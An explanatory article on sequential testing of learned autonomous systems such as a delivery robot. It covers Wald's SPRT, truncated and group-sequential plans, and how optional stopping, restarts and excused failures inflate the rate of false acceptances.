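# Sequential testing of learned autonomous systems: stopping rules and large operational domains

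## What does a sequential test of an autonomous system decide?

A sequential test is a statistical test whose length depends on its own results. After each run or batch of runs, the testers use the results so far to decide whether to continue, stop and accept a claim about the system, or stop and reject it. In a fixed-sample test, they choose the number of runs beforehand and judge the results once, at the end. Sequential tests can save money because a few runs are often enough to recognise a very good or very bad system. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government, traces the idea to 1929. Dodge and Romig proposed that year that factory inspectors check a small sample from each batch of goods, and take a larger one only if the first result was borderline.

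Sequential testing of an autonomous machine usually evaluates a claim about how often the machine fails. Much of the difficulty is in defining "how often", so the definitions come first.

### The machine and its domain

A learned autonomous system is a machine that acts without continuous human control and whose behaviour comes from training on data. These two properties are separate. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for military test teams, uses "autonomy" to mean that people have delegated a task to a machine, and treats artificial intelligence as one way of doing the task. A cargo vehicle might use a trained network to interpret its camera images and hand-written rules to choose its route. It could also be autonomous with no trained parts.

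Testing is so important because part of the system is trained. Engineers can read hand-written rules, at least in principle, but they cannot read a policy (the trained rule that turns a robot's observations into actions) in the same way. The guidebook gives the example of a vision component that seems to recognise stop signs but in fact triggers a stop at anything of a certain shade of red. Nobody wrote that rule or would find it by inspecting the code, so it goes unnoticed until the vehicle stops for something else of that shade, such as an awning.

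The example throughout will be a small delivery robot that carries parcels along the pavements of one town. A trip counts as a failure if the robot does not bring its parcel to the right door without human help. Its operator will put it into service only if it fails on fewer than 10% of trips, and its developers hope that the true figure is 5%. (For a car, 10% would be a catastrophe. It is a convenient number for seeing how the tests work, and very rare failures bring troubles of their own.)

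The robot's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work: specific pavements, by day and by night, in rain but not in snow. A scenario is one fully specified situation within that domain, including the street, the kerb height, the light, and the speed of a particular approaching dog. Researchers also use the word more loosely. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list four levels of scenario, from a sentence such as "a dog crosses the robot's path" to a "concrete" scenario in which every parameter has a value. We use the concrete sense here because only concrete scenarios can be run and scored.

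The ODD is a set of scenarios and does not specify how often each one occurs. It includes both an ordinary dry day and a night-time flood, although the first is far more common. The operational profile gives the probability of each scenario in real use.

### One number for the whole domain

With a profile in hand, the failure probability is the chance that the system fails on a scenario drawn at random from it. Zhao and colleagues write it as an integral, because speeds and distances vary continuously. For a list of separate scenarios it is a sum:

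θ = Σ (probability of scenario *x*) × (1 if the system fails in *x*, 0 if it does not)

As a simplified example, suppose the robot's town contained only four scenarios, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and the robot failed in the last two. Then θ would be 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, exactly the operator's limit. If the developers fixed one of the two failures, θ would fall to the hoped-for 0.05. If the robot sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded in the same scenario, because a wheel slipped or a sensor was noisy, that scenario's probability of failure would replace the 1 or 0 in the calculation.

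This sum weights each failure by how often its scenario occurs, so the number of known faults is a poor guide to θ. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of these and barely change θ. Because θ depends on the profile as well as the policy, moving a robot to a hillier town changes θ even if its software stays the same.

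Trips are separate trials, so θ is a probability per trip. A team that logged miles or hours would estimate a rate instead, using slightly different mathematics. With any unit, the testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, because crashes, near misses and human interventions occur at very different rates.

### Two ways to be wrong

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that is rejected only if the data give strong evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the robot fails on at least 10% of trips, so concluding that it fails less often requires strong evidence.

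This choice makes the vocabulary confusing, because *rejecting* the null hypothesis means *accepting* the robot. If the testers reject the null when it is true, they pass a robot that does not meet the claim. This false acceptance is a type I error, and its allowed probability is alpha. Failing a robot that does meet the claim is a false rejection, or type II error, and its allowed probability is beta. Wojton and colleagues follow the usual convention in calling one minus the probability of a type I error the test's confidence, and one minus the probability of a type II error its power.

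Confidence in this sense describes the test procedure. A test with 95% confidence passes a robot that is exactly at the 10% limit at most one time in twenty. A robot that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on what share of the robots tested are bad.

A false acceptance exposes pedestrians to a bad robot, while a false rejection makes developers rework a good one. Testers therefore usually fix alpha first and then see how small a beta their testing budget allows.

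### Twenty-nine trips

The simplest sufficient plan is to make 29 trips, drawn at random from the operational profile, and pass the robot only if none of them fails.

A robot that fails on exactly 10% of trips succeeds on any one trip with probability 0.9. If the trips are independent, it succeeds on all 29 with probability 0.9^29, or about 0.047, which is just under 5%. With 28 trips the probability would be about 0.052, just over 5%. A robot that fails more often is less likely to pass. One that fails on 20% of trips, for example, would pass the 29-trip test less than twice in a thousand attempts. Among robots that fail on at least 10% of trips, the 10% robot therefore has the highest chance of passing, so 29 trips without a failure reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

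The plan protects the public with only 29 trips, but it often rejects acceptable robots. If the robot succeeds on each trip with probability 0.95, as the developers hope, it will complete all 29 with probability 0.95^29, or about 0.23. The plan would therefore fail this acceptable robot 77% of the time. Even a robot that fails on only 1% of trips would be rejected about one time in four.

Allowing a failure or two makes a good robot more likely to pass, but it requires more trips. With 46 trips and one permitted failure, alpha stays just below 5%, and the chance of passing a robot that fails on 5% of trips rises only to about 32%. A fixed-sample plan needs well over 200 trips to bring beta down to 10%. Most of the interest in sequential testing comes from the gap between that number and the 29 trips needed when no failures are allowed.

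The 0.047 also rests on the assumptions that the trips are independent, the failure probability stays the same from trip to trip, and the scenarios come from the profile. Twenty-nine clean trips along the same dry pavement at noon would provide a good deal of evidence about that pavement at noon but very little about the town. Zhao and colleagues note that software updates and changing surroundings can break the constant-rate assumption, though they still regard models that make it as useful approximations.

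### What testers may change along the way

Even the 29-trip plan can be run as a sequential test. If the robot fails on trip 3, it can no longer pass, so the team can skip the other 26 trips. "Stop at the first failure, or after 29 successes" is a stopping rule, meaning a rule that uses only the results so far to determine whether testing continues or ends. It leaves both error probabilities unchanged because it cuts only trips that can't affect the verdict. A robot at the limit, failing on 10% of trips, would make about 9.5 trips on average instead of 29, and one that fails on 5% would make about 15.5.

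Other rules can stop a test while the remaining trials could still change the verdict, and they need more careful mathematics. The best known dates from the Second World War, when a US Navy captain wanted a rule, specified in advance, for ending anti-aircraft gunnery trials early. In response, Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses as the results come in.

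A good stopping rule can use the developers' expectations without depending on them. Wojton and colleagues quote the statistician George Barnard, who observed in 1946 that testers may use plausible guesses about the true result when they design a sequential experiment. A wrong guess means extra work but does not invalidate the result. If the team plans around 5% and the true rate is 7%, the test may take longer, but a robot at the 10% limit is no more likely to pass.

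So far only the number of runs has depended on the results, but in practice testers adapt much more. Suppose the robot has tipped over once in ten trips under one of these longer plans, at a wet kerb. The team could keep making random trips until the tally is clear either way. It could send the robot to twenty other wet kerbs to see how bad the problem is. Or it could retrain the policy on wet kerbs and carry on from trip 11. People call all three adaptive or sequential testing, but they affect the question the test was supposed to answer in very different ways.

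If only the number of runs changes, the test still decides the same question, because the trips still come from the profile and the team is still measuring the same θ. But the error calculation must allow for the team having looked at the results along the way.

When the team also uses the results to choose which conditions to test next, the raw failure rate no longer estimates θ. Eight failures at twenty wet kerbs suggest a failure probability of about 40% at wet kerbs, but θ also covers the other conditions the robot meets in the town. To estimate θ, the team has to reweight the results by how often each condition occurs, so it has to know the profile.

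Changing the system is the most drastic of the three. The first ten trips tested the robot as it was before the retraining. They may still be evidence about the retrained robot, perhaps good evidence, but someone has to argue for that. Anyone who adds together the tallies from before and after the retraining is assuming it without argument.

Wojton and colleagues divide the field along similar lines. In their terms, sequential testing and sequential estimation are methods in which only the number of observations depends on the results. Testing ends in a decision about a hypothesis, while estimation produces a figure, such as the probability that a projectile will perforate a given piece of armour. Some estimation methods only update that figure and have no stopping criterion. When the conditions of the runs also depend on earlier results, they call it sequential design. The categories overlap,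 since a design may serve a test or an estimate. Retraining the robot halfway through has no obvious place among them, because all three are ways of gathering data about a system and don't cover what to do when the system changes.

### Why the question is pressing now

Testers of autonomous systems have good reason to want adaptive methods. The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors, from humidity to sun angle, along with terrain, traffic, bystanders and adversaries, and puts the possible combinations of conditions and scenarios "in the range of billions to trillions". Thirty factors with just two settings each give about a billion combinations. At one trip a minute, the delivery robot would need about 1,900 years to make a billion trips. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, states in webinar slides on a companion guidebook for AI-enabled systems that comprehensive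 testing is "no longer feasible" for many such systems.

The 29-trip plan gives the same guarantee whether the town holds a thousand scenarios or a trillion, because θ is an average and a random sample estimates an average equally well in either case. A large domain still causes two problems. Twenty-nine trips visit at most 29 scenarios, so they reveal almost nothing about any particular part of the domain, and a robot can pass on average while failing badly in one part. Someone must also know the operational profile of a trillion scenarios well enough to draw from it.

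The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook recommends sequential testing as one of the scientific test and analysis techniques, the statistical methods that the department's regulations require. It says that testing should build on earlier results and that this adaptive approach "allows for efficient use of testing resources over vast autonomy domains". The passage gives no stopping rule or error probabilities, and the surrounding chapters give no stopping rule either. The closest method they describe plots failures over time, as engineers do to track the reliability of a new engine, and forecasts when the system will reach a suitable level. This forecast is useful to a programme manager, but a tester cannot use it to decide whether another trip is necessary or to work out how often a bad system would pass.

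The guidebook also encourages the other two kinds of adaptation. It advises testers to use large batches of cheap runs to discard conditions in which the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily, and to spend the expensive runs on the rest. It also advises them to test continuously while developers update the software, in some programmes weekly or even daily. Both practices are sensible for finding and fixing faults, but they make the final tally harder to interpret, so the missing stopping rule is a larger gap than it might seem.

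The gap also exists outside the military. Zhao and colleagues list the stopping rule first among the unanswered questions in scenario-based testing of self-driving cars. The second is the residual risk, the probability of failure that remains after all the testing and repair.

Wojton and colleagues found sequential methods "underused" in recent defence testing, although an older military reliability handbook, MIL-HDBK-781A, already contains test plans based on the SPRT. Some of the reasons they report are practical. Programmes often fix the number of runs, the conditions and the budget years ahead, in documents that are hard to change. Scoring a run can take longer than the gap before the next one. Sometimes the people involved cannot agree on whether the last run was a failure, so a stopping rule that depends on that result cannot be applied.

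## How does a sequential test know when to stop?

Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance wanted to end gunnery trials early. Testing new ordnance could take thousands of rounds, and much of the firing seemed pointless. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), which draws on a memoir by the statistician W. Allen Wallis, includes an officer's remark that someone "wise and experienced" could often tell after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that the ordnance was far better or far worse than hoped. The officer asked whether a mechanical rule could do the same.

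Wallis directed the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University. In 1943 he and the economist Milton Friedman noticed that a test that was slightly inefficient at its full length could still be better overall if it had a good chance of finishing early. They suspected that the idea was important, but Wallis doubted that they had the mathematics to develop it, so they took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. Wald was unenthusiastic. The next day he phoned to say that the idea was logical, but that he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to build them.

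The British statistician George Barnard developed the same test independently (Lai, *Sequential Analysis*, 2001). American officials kept the method secret from the enemy for a time, and Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

### Comparing two failure rates

Wald's test, the SPRT, compares two specific hypotheses. For the delivery robot these are that it fails on 10% of trips, the operator's limit, and that it fails on 5%, the developers' hope. After every trip the testers calculate how much more probable the results so far would be at 5% than at 10%. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio:

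R = (probability of these results at a 5% failure rate) / (probability of these results at a 10% failure rate)

If the trips are independent, their probabilities multiply, so R is easy to update. It starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. After ten trips with one failure, R is about 0.81, so these results are slightly more probable for a bad robot than for a good one.

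Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log R = 0.054 × (number of successes) − 0.693 × (number of failures)

One failure offsets the evidence from about 13 successes. Most trips succeed under either hypothesis, so a success is only weak evidence for the lower failure rate, while a failure is twice as likely at the higher rate.

The testers accept the robot when R reaches an upper limit A and reject it when R falls to a lower limit B. Wald's way of choosing the limits takes only a few lines. Consider every possible sequence of results that ends in acceptance. Each is at least A times as probable for a 5% robot as for a 10% robot, because R has reached A. Adding up all these sequences shows that a 5% robot is at least A times as likely to pass as a 10% robot. The good robot should pass with probability 1 − beta and the bad one with probability alpha, so:

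1 − beta ≥ A × alpha, which means A ≤ (1 − beta)/alpha

The same reasoning about sequences that end in rejection gives B ≥ beta/(1 − alpha).

Wald treated both inequalities as equalities. This is an approximation, because the last trip usually carries R slightly past the limit, but the effect is small. With alpha and beta both set at 5%, neither true error probability can exceed 5.3%, and their sum cannot exceed 10%. The argument holds for sequences of any length, so the likelihood ratio is also the simplest example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence used in tests that stay valid whenever they stop.

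### The robot's test, trip by trip

For the robot, A is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and B is 1/19. On the log scale the limits are plus and minus 2.944. The testers can work out in advance what these limits mean in trips and failures, and then they need no logarithms on the pavement:

| Failures so far | Accept on reaching trip | Reject if the latest failure came by trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | – |
| 1 | 69 | – |
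| 2 | 83 | – |
| 3 | 96 | – |
| 4 | 110 | – |
| 5 | 124 | 14 |
| 6 | 138 | 28 |
| 7 | 152 | 42 |
| 8 | 166 | 56 |

Suppose the robot succeeds on its first eight trips and then tips over on the ninth. The log ratio is 0.43 after the eighth trip, and the failure lowers it to −0.26. Thirty successes raise it to 1.36, and a second failure, on trip 40, lowers it to 0.67. The robot fails again on trip 62, which leaves the log ratio at 1.11. It then completes 34 trips in a row. On trip 96 the log ratio reaches 2.949, just over the limit, and the testers accept the robot despite its three failures.

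The average length of such a test is roughly the average final log ratio divided by the average change per trip. For a 5% robot, each trip adds an average of 0.95 × 0.054 − 0.05 × 0.693, or about 0.0167, to the log ratio. The test ends near +2.944 in 95% of cases and near −2.944 in the other 5%, so the average final log ratio is about 2.65, and the test takes about 2.65 / 0.0167, or 159, trips. For a 10% robot, the average change is −0.0207 and the average final log ratio is −2.65, so the test takes about 128 trips.

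A fixed-sample test with the same two error rates needs about 290 trips by the usual normal approximation, and an exact count comes out nearer 300. The sequential test therefore saves about 45% of the trips if the robot is as good as its developers hope, and more than half if it is at the operator's limit. (Wald's formula ignores the overshoot at the end, so the true averages are a few trips higher for the good robot and perhaps ten higher for the bad one.)

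The same method works for other true failure rates:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 63 |
| 5% | 95% | 159 |
| 7.2% | about 50% | 231 |
| 10% | 5% | 128 |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 31 |

Unlike the 29-trip plan, the SPRT almost never rejects a robot with a 1% failure rate, but it needs about 34 more trips. Tests run longest for robots whose failure rates fall between the two rates the test is designed to distinguish.

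### How good is Wald's test?

Wald suspected early on that no other test could do better than the SPRT, and he and Jacob Wolfowitz proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948). Among all tests of the same two hypotheses whose error probabilities are no larger than the SPRT's, the SPRT needs the fewest observations on average under both hypotheses. A rival therefore can't handle good robots faster on average, even by being slower with bad ones.

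It covers only failure rates of exactly 5% and 10%, though, and a real robot's rate may be different. At a rate of around 7.2%, the effects of successes and failures on the log ratio balance, so it tends neither to rise nor to fall. The test then takes about 231 trips on average. Treating the log ratio as a random walk suggests that more than a quarter of these tests would run past 290 trips and about one in ten would still be undecided after 500.

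For the robot, even the SPRT's worst average length is below that of the fixed-sample test, but stricter error rates remove this advantage. With alpha and beta at 1%, a robot in the middle needs close to 600 trips on average, about as many as the fixed-sample test. At 0.1%, it needs about 1,270, while the fixed-sample test needs about 1,020. Lai points to the same weakness in tests of the mean of a normal distribution, where the SPRT's worst expected length can be considerably greater than that of the best fixed-sample test.

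Statisticians have found several ways round it. In 1976 Gary Lorden analysed a test that adds a third rate between the other two, such as 7.2% for the robot. The testers compare 7.2% with 10% and, separately, with 5%. They stop as soon as they have strong enough evidence against either rate, accepting the robot if they have ruled out 10% and rejecting it if they have ruled out 5%. A robot that fails on 7.2% of trips steadily produces evidence against both, so the test no longer stalls. Lai's own method, from 1988, replaces the chosen middle rate with the failure rate observed so far and lowers the limit as the trips accumulate. In simulations it did almost as well as a test designed with knowledge of the true rate.

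The operator's claim is also broader than the SPRT's hypotheses. "Fails on fewer than 10% of trips" is a composite hypothesis, which covers a range of rates. This doesn't weaken the public's protection because, as in the 29-trip plan, worse robots are less likely to pass. The test is less reliable for failure rates between 5% and 10%, which statisticians call the indifference zone. A robot that fails on 7.2% of trips meets the operator's claim but has only an even chance of passing.

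Testers set the width of that zone when they choose the hoped-for rate, and a wider zone shortens the test. If the robot's developers aimed for 2.5% instead of 5%, a robot that achieved it would pass after about 61 trips on average. But a 5% robot would then pass only about 60% of the time, so developers who fall slightly short of an ambitious target run a greater risk of failing the test.

The theorem also requires independent trips with a constant failure rate. This matters more here than in a fixed-sample test, because the order of the trips can affect the verdict. A team that makes all 300 planned trips gets the same tally whether the rainy ones come first or last, but if it runs an SPRT and starts with the easy streets, the robot may pass on trip 55 without having met a wet kerb. Drawing every trip at random from the operational profile avoids this, but it is awkward in practice because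 the team can't control the weather. Trips made in a single afternoon also share the same weather and roadworks, so their failures may cluster.

### Setting a maximum length

A programme manager can't budget for a test with no maximum length, so practical plans are usually truncated. If the log ratio has crossed neither limit after a set number of trips, the testers decide anyway. For the robot, they might stop at trip 290. With 17 failures or fewer they would already have accepted it, and with 25 or more they would already have rejected it. They could accept it with 18 to 20 failures, because the log ratio is still above zero, and reject it with 21 to 24.

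Forcing a decision in these close cases raises both error probabilities a little, so the testers have to recalculate the risks for the truncated plan and, if necessary, move the limits to compensate. MIL-HDBK-781A, the Department of Defense's *Handbook for Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments*, shifts the acceptance and rejection lines in its own plans to bring the true risks closer to the intended ones.

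The handbook deals mainly with equipment that runs continuously, so it uses the mean time between failures instead of a failure probability per trip. It also swaps the symbols, so alpha is the producer's risk of having good equipment rejected and beta is the consumer's risk of accepting bad equipment. It measures the gap between the two hypotheses by the discrimination ratio, which is the better mean time divided by the worse one. For the robot, the corresponding ratio of failure rates is 2.

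Two pieces of its advice apply to autonomous systems. Managers should budget for the maximum length of a sequential test rather than count on an early finish, and they should choose a fixed-duration test if they need an estimate of reliability as well as a pass or fail result. In the example above, the robot passed with three failures in 96 trips, but 3% would be an optimistic estimate of its failure rate because the rule stops the test when the record looks good.

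Truncation at 290 trips was a convenient choice for the robot, but standard plans often allow more. A reliability manual from SaRS, the UK's Safety and Reliability Society, compares a sequential test with a fixed one for the same requirements. The sequential test has a longer maximum duration, even after truncation, but a shorter expected duration if the equipment is as good as hoped or better.

Published plans also need checking. *Improvement on "Sequential Testing" in MIL-HDBK-781A and IEC 61124* describes a method that divides the test time into small steps, calculates the exact probability of each outcome and searches for the best truncation point. The method showed that the error probabilities for one family of plans in the 2006 edition of IEC 61124, an international standard, were off by as much as a factor of two.

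Even very short truncated tests can save a good deal of testing. *The Number of Tests Needed to Detect an Increase in the Proportion* (Telford, 1992) gives the example of checking whether the share of defective missiles has risen from 15% to 40%, where each test destroys a missile. With a 25% chance of error allowed on each side and a maximum of 12 tests, the sequential plan needed between 5 and 5.5 tests on average, while the nearest fixed-sample plan needed 9.

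### Judging the results in batches

The SPRT assumes that someone scores each run before the next one starts. This is often impossible, so group-sequential designs divide the runs into batches and apply a stopping rule only at the end of each batch. Telford's article has a simple version with two batches of six missiles. If none of the first six is defective, the testers conclude that nothing has changed. If three or more are defective, they conclude that the defect rate has risen. They fire the second six only if one or two are defective. This plan uses 9 to 9.5 missiles on average. It saves fewer missiles than the one-at-a-time plan but is easier to organise.

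Most of the theory comes from medical trials, where doctors at many hospitals treat patients without knowing who received which treatment, so nobody can examine the results continuously. Checking the results several times against an ordinary 5% threshold would raise the false acceptance rate well above 5%. Trial designers therefore set a stricter threshold for each check, so that the chance of a false acceptance across all the checks is 5%.

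Two well-known designs divide that 5% differently. Stuart Pocock's, from 1977, uses the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's, from 1979, makes early stopping very hard and keeps the last threshold close to that of a test with a single look. Suppose the robot makes up to 300 trips in five batches of 60. Under Pocock's design, each look requires a record that a robot that fails on 10% of trips would match only about 1.7% of the time. The robot could pass after its first batch with at most one failure. Under O'Brien and Fleming's design, the first look requires a record that a 10% robot would match less than once in 20,000 attempts. Sixty trips without a failure would not be enough, because a 10% robot would achieve that about once in 560 attempts.

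Giving the robot a chance to pass early makes the final threshold stricter. After all 300 trips, Pocock's design allows at most 18 failures and O'Brien and Fleming's allows 20, compared with 21 for a test with a single look at the end. Pocock's design therefore suits a team that expects the robot to be very good and wants to finish quickly, while O'Brien and Fleming's suits a team that mainly wants protection against an early fluke. Both thresholds are only for passing, so a complete plan also has a rejection line for deciding when to give up on a bad robot.

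Both designs assume batches of equal size, but batches at test ranges are rarely equal. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed an error-spending function, which fixes in advance how much of alpha the testers may have used by each stage of the test. With the simplest function, the share of alpha spent equals the share of trips completed. If dry weather lets the team make 90 of its 300 trips (30%) before the first look, it may spend 30% of the 5% alpha, or 1.5 percentage points, and it calculates the threshold for that look from this amount. The batches can be any size, as long as the team does not time its looks according to how well the robot is doing.

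Lai credits the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial with persuading doctors that these methods were worthwhile. The trial, which began in 1978, gave the drug propranolol or a placebo to people who had survived a heart attack. A monitoring board reviewed the data at planned intervals, using the O'Brien-Fleming boundary along with less formal arguments. The trial ended in October 1981, eight months early, with a positive result. Stopping early did not reduce the number of patients, who had all enrolled in the first 27 months, but it gave doctors an effective treatment sooner.

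### Why defence testers seldom use these designs

Batches ease some of the obstacles that keep sequential methods out of defence testing, where programmes fix their runs years ahead, scoring is slow and people disagree about what counts as a failure. A test plan can specify a maximum number of runs and the dates of the looks, and analysts can finish scoring one batch before the next begins. For disputes over scoring, which batches don't settle, the Department of Defense's reliability handbook recommends that everyone agree on the definition of a failure and the scoring criteria before the test starts.

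Deciding when to stop is harder when a programme judges a system by several measures, as most do. Wojton and colleagues report that sequential designs have problems when testers track many measures and different conditions affect each one. The robot's operator may care about collisions, late deliveries and damaged parcels as well as completed trips. If the test ends as soon as the completion rate is clear, testers may have too few trips to estimate the collision rate.

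Medical researchers face similar difficulties and routinely use sequential methods. Wojton and colleagues suggest that defence testers look to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, which lets researchers change a trial in response to its results if they planned for the changes beforehand. They also recommend data monitoring committees, which review the evidence during a trial and advise whether to continue it. For autonomous systems, they cite a 2016 workshop whose participants wanted sequential testing in near real time and complained that a person still had to choose each new test point.

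In *How Much Testing is Enough?*, Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019) rated the defence community's progress on that question over 25 years as "substantial" for the use of statistics in general and "minimal" for artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

Two years later, Medlin, Ahrens and colleagues at the same institute simulated tests of a radar that sometimes fails to detect an incoming projectile (*Case Study on Applying Sequential Analyses in Operational Testing*, 2021, later published in *Quality Engineering*). They compared the SPRT's average number of runs with the number needed for an exact binomial test, the fixed-sample method that defence testers commonly use, and concluded that wider use of sequential analysis could save money and time.

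They set both error rates at 20%, far looser than the 5% used for the robot. At 20%, the robot's test would also be much shorter. A robot that fails on 5% of trips would need between 50 and 60 trips on average, compared with nearly 80 for a fixed-sample test. But one in five robots at the operator's limit would go into service.

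## What goes wrong when testers stop on results without a plan?

Testers can look at the results many times in Wald's test and the batch designs because the limits account for every look, but the limit in a fixed-sample test accounts for only one. A team that applies that limit repeatedly, and stops when it likes the result, passes bad systems more often than it thinks. Optional stopping is the statistical term for ending or extending a test because of the results so far. Wojton and colleagues class repeated looks as data snooping when the test doesn't account for them.

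Stopping on results without a plan is an old and common habit. For *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978), Pocock surveyed the organisers of 50 cancer trials and received 40 replies. In 34 of the trials, the organisers had set the number of patients in advance, but 33 had analysed their results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

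### How extra looks add up

Suppose the delivery robot fails on exactly 10% of trips, so it ought to be rejected. Its testers plan the 29-trip test, and the robot fails once. One failure in 46 trips would also meet the 5% standard, so they make another 17 trips. If the robot fails a second time, they aim for two failures in 61, and so on. Each of these would be a legitimate plan on its own, but used one after another they keep giving the robot new chances:

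| Look at trip | Failures allowed | Chance that a 10% robot has passed | Chance that a 5% robot has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 7.2% | 37% |
| 61 | 2 | 9.0% | 48% |
| 76 | 3 | 10.3% | 56% |
| 89 | 4 | 11.5% | 63% |

After five looks, the bad robot's chance of passing has more than doubled. The good robot's chance has nearly tripled, which helps explain why testers are tempted to peek. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, an article on psychology experiments, also notes that peeking raises both the error rate and the power. It cites simulations in which researchers tested ten observations and added ten more after each non-significant result, up to four times. This raised the false positive rate from 5% to 14.3%.

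Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that robot researchers often compare two policies on only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene each time. If the policies are closely matched, so few trials often leave the result unclear, which gives researchers a reason to add more. With a fixed-sample test, they can't validly add a few trials and rerun the test on the total.

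Statisticians knew long ago that enough looks would eventually make a true null hypothesis appear false, but they didn't know whether this took fifty looks or an absurdly large number. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, worked out the answer for several kinds of data. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces some of their figures, and Pocock gives the same series, rounded, for more numbers of looks. Each row shows the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level when the null hypothesis is true:

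| Number of looks | Normally distributed measurements | Yes-or-no results, one per look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | – |
| 5 | 14% | – |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |
| Unlimited | 100% | – |

False positives build up more slowly with yes-or-no results because the first few looks cannot produce one. Five heads in a row are not enough to show at the 5% level that a coin is biased either way, since a fair coin gives five identical results 6.25% of the time. This protection mostly disappears if testers look after each batch instead of each result. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) simulated comparisons of two equally good robot policies, looking after every 100 attempts at a task, up to 1,200 attempts. An ordinary test at the 5% level wrongly promoted the new policy 16.1% of the time.

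Batch designs use stricter thresholds to correct for the error that repeated looks add. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson's two-page note with explaining this to doctors. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each brings the overall error back to 5%.

### Why unlimited looks always succeed

The 100% in the last row follows from a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. For the robot, define a score after *n* trips:

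z = (0.1*n* − number of failures) / √(0.09*n*)

The numerator of z is how many fewer failures the robot has had than the average for a robot that fails on 10% of trips, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. A fixed-sample test with many trips passes the robot if z is above about 1.64. If the robot fails on exactly 10% of trips, z fluctuates around zero and has about a 5% chance of being above 1.64 at any single look late in the test.

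According to the theorem, the peaks of z keep returning close to √(2 log log *n*), using natural logarithms, which is about 1.97 at a thousand trips and 2.29 at a million. This quantity grows extremely slowly but without limit, while the threshold stays at 1.64, so z must eventually cross the threshold.

By trip 100,000, the first 1,000 trips make up only 1% of the data, so the score is almost a fresh draw with its own 5% chance of passing. The same happens by trip 10 million. A team that never stops testing gets an unlimited number of these draws, so a robot exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually. That certainty applies only at the limit. A robot that fails on 12% of trips may pass early by luck, but as trips accumulate, its score drifts steadily away from the threshold.

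### Starting again after a failure

Restarting a test is worse than extending it, because the team also throws away the bad news. Suppose the robot fails on trip 12 of its 29-trip test. The testers blame teething troubles, change nothing, and start again from trip 1. A 10% robot has a 4.7% chance of passing each attempt, so its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.047)^20 ≈ 0.62

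If testers abandon each attempt at the first failure and start again, a robot that fails on 10% of trips needs about 200 trips on average to produce 29 clean ones in a row. That is fewer than a fixed-sample test with 5% error rates would require. Their report of "29 trips, no failures" would be true, but a reader could not interpret it without knowing about the abandoned attempts.

Checking a growing tally 20 times raises a 5% error rate only to about 25%, because each check reuses earlier results. Separate attempts share no results, so the chance of a false acceptance grows much faster. To keep that chance at 5% across 20 attempts, the testers would have to require 57 clean trips in each.

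### Excused failures and convenient measures

A team can also get a second chance by removing the failure from the record. Suppose the robot fails once in 29 trips, and the testers decide that the failed trip was invalid because a child had blocked the pavement. They replace it with another trip, which succeeds. A robot that fails on 10% of trips will pass 18% of the time if the testers will excuse one failure this way, and 39% of the time if they will excuse two.

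Some trips are invalid, but testers can bias the results if they check only the failed ones for reasons to exclude them. A successful trip may also be invalid, for example because a passer-by held a gate open, but testers have no motive to investigate it. They can avoid this problem by writing down what makes a trip invalid before they start, and asking someone who doesn't know the outcome to apply the rule.

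Choosing the measure after seeing the results has a similar effect. If a team tests four unrelated measures at the 5% level and reports whichever looks best, it has about a 19% chance of a false success. The chance is smaller if the measures are related, but it is usually still above 5%.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, gives a frank account of how this happens. The project examined a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. One headline finding was that the network, as released, did worse than predicting no change. It held under only one of four ways of averaging the errors, and Singh withdrew it. Singh had also described a decision rule as pre-registered, but the rule entered the project's version history 2.9 hours after the runs it governed had finished.

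Outsiders can seldom tell when testers have stopped on results without a plan. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites earlier work that found that robot-learning papers report trial counts and success criteria inadequately.

### Why the final score is misleading

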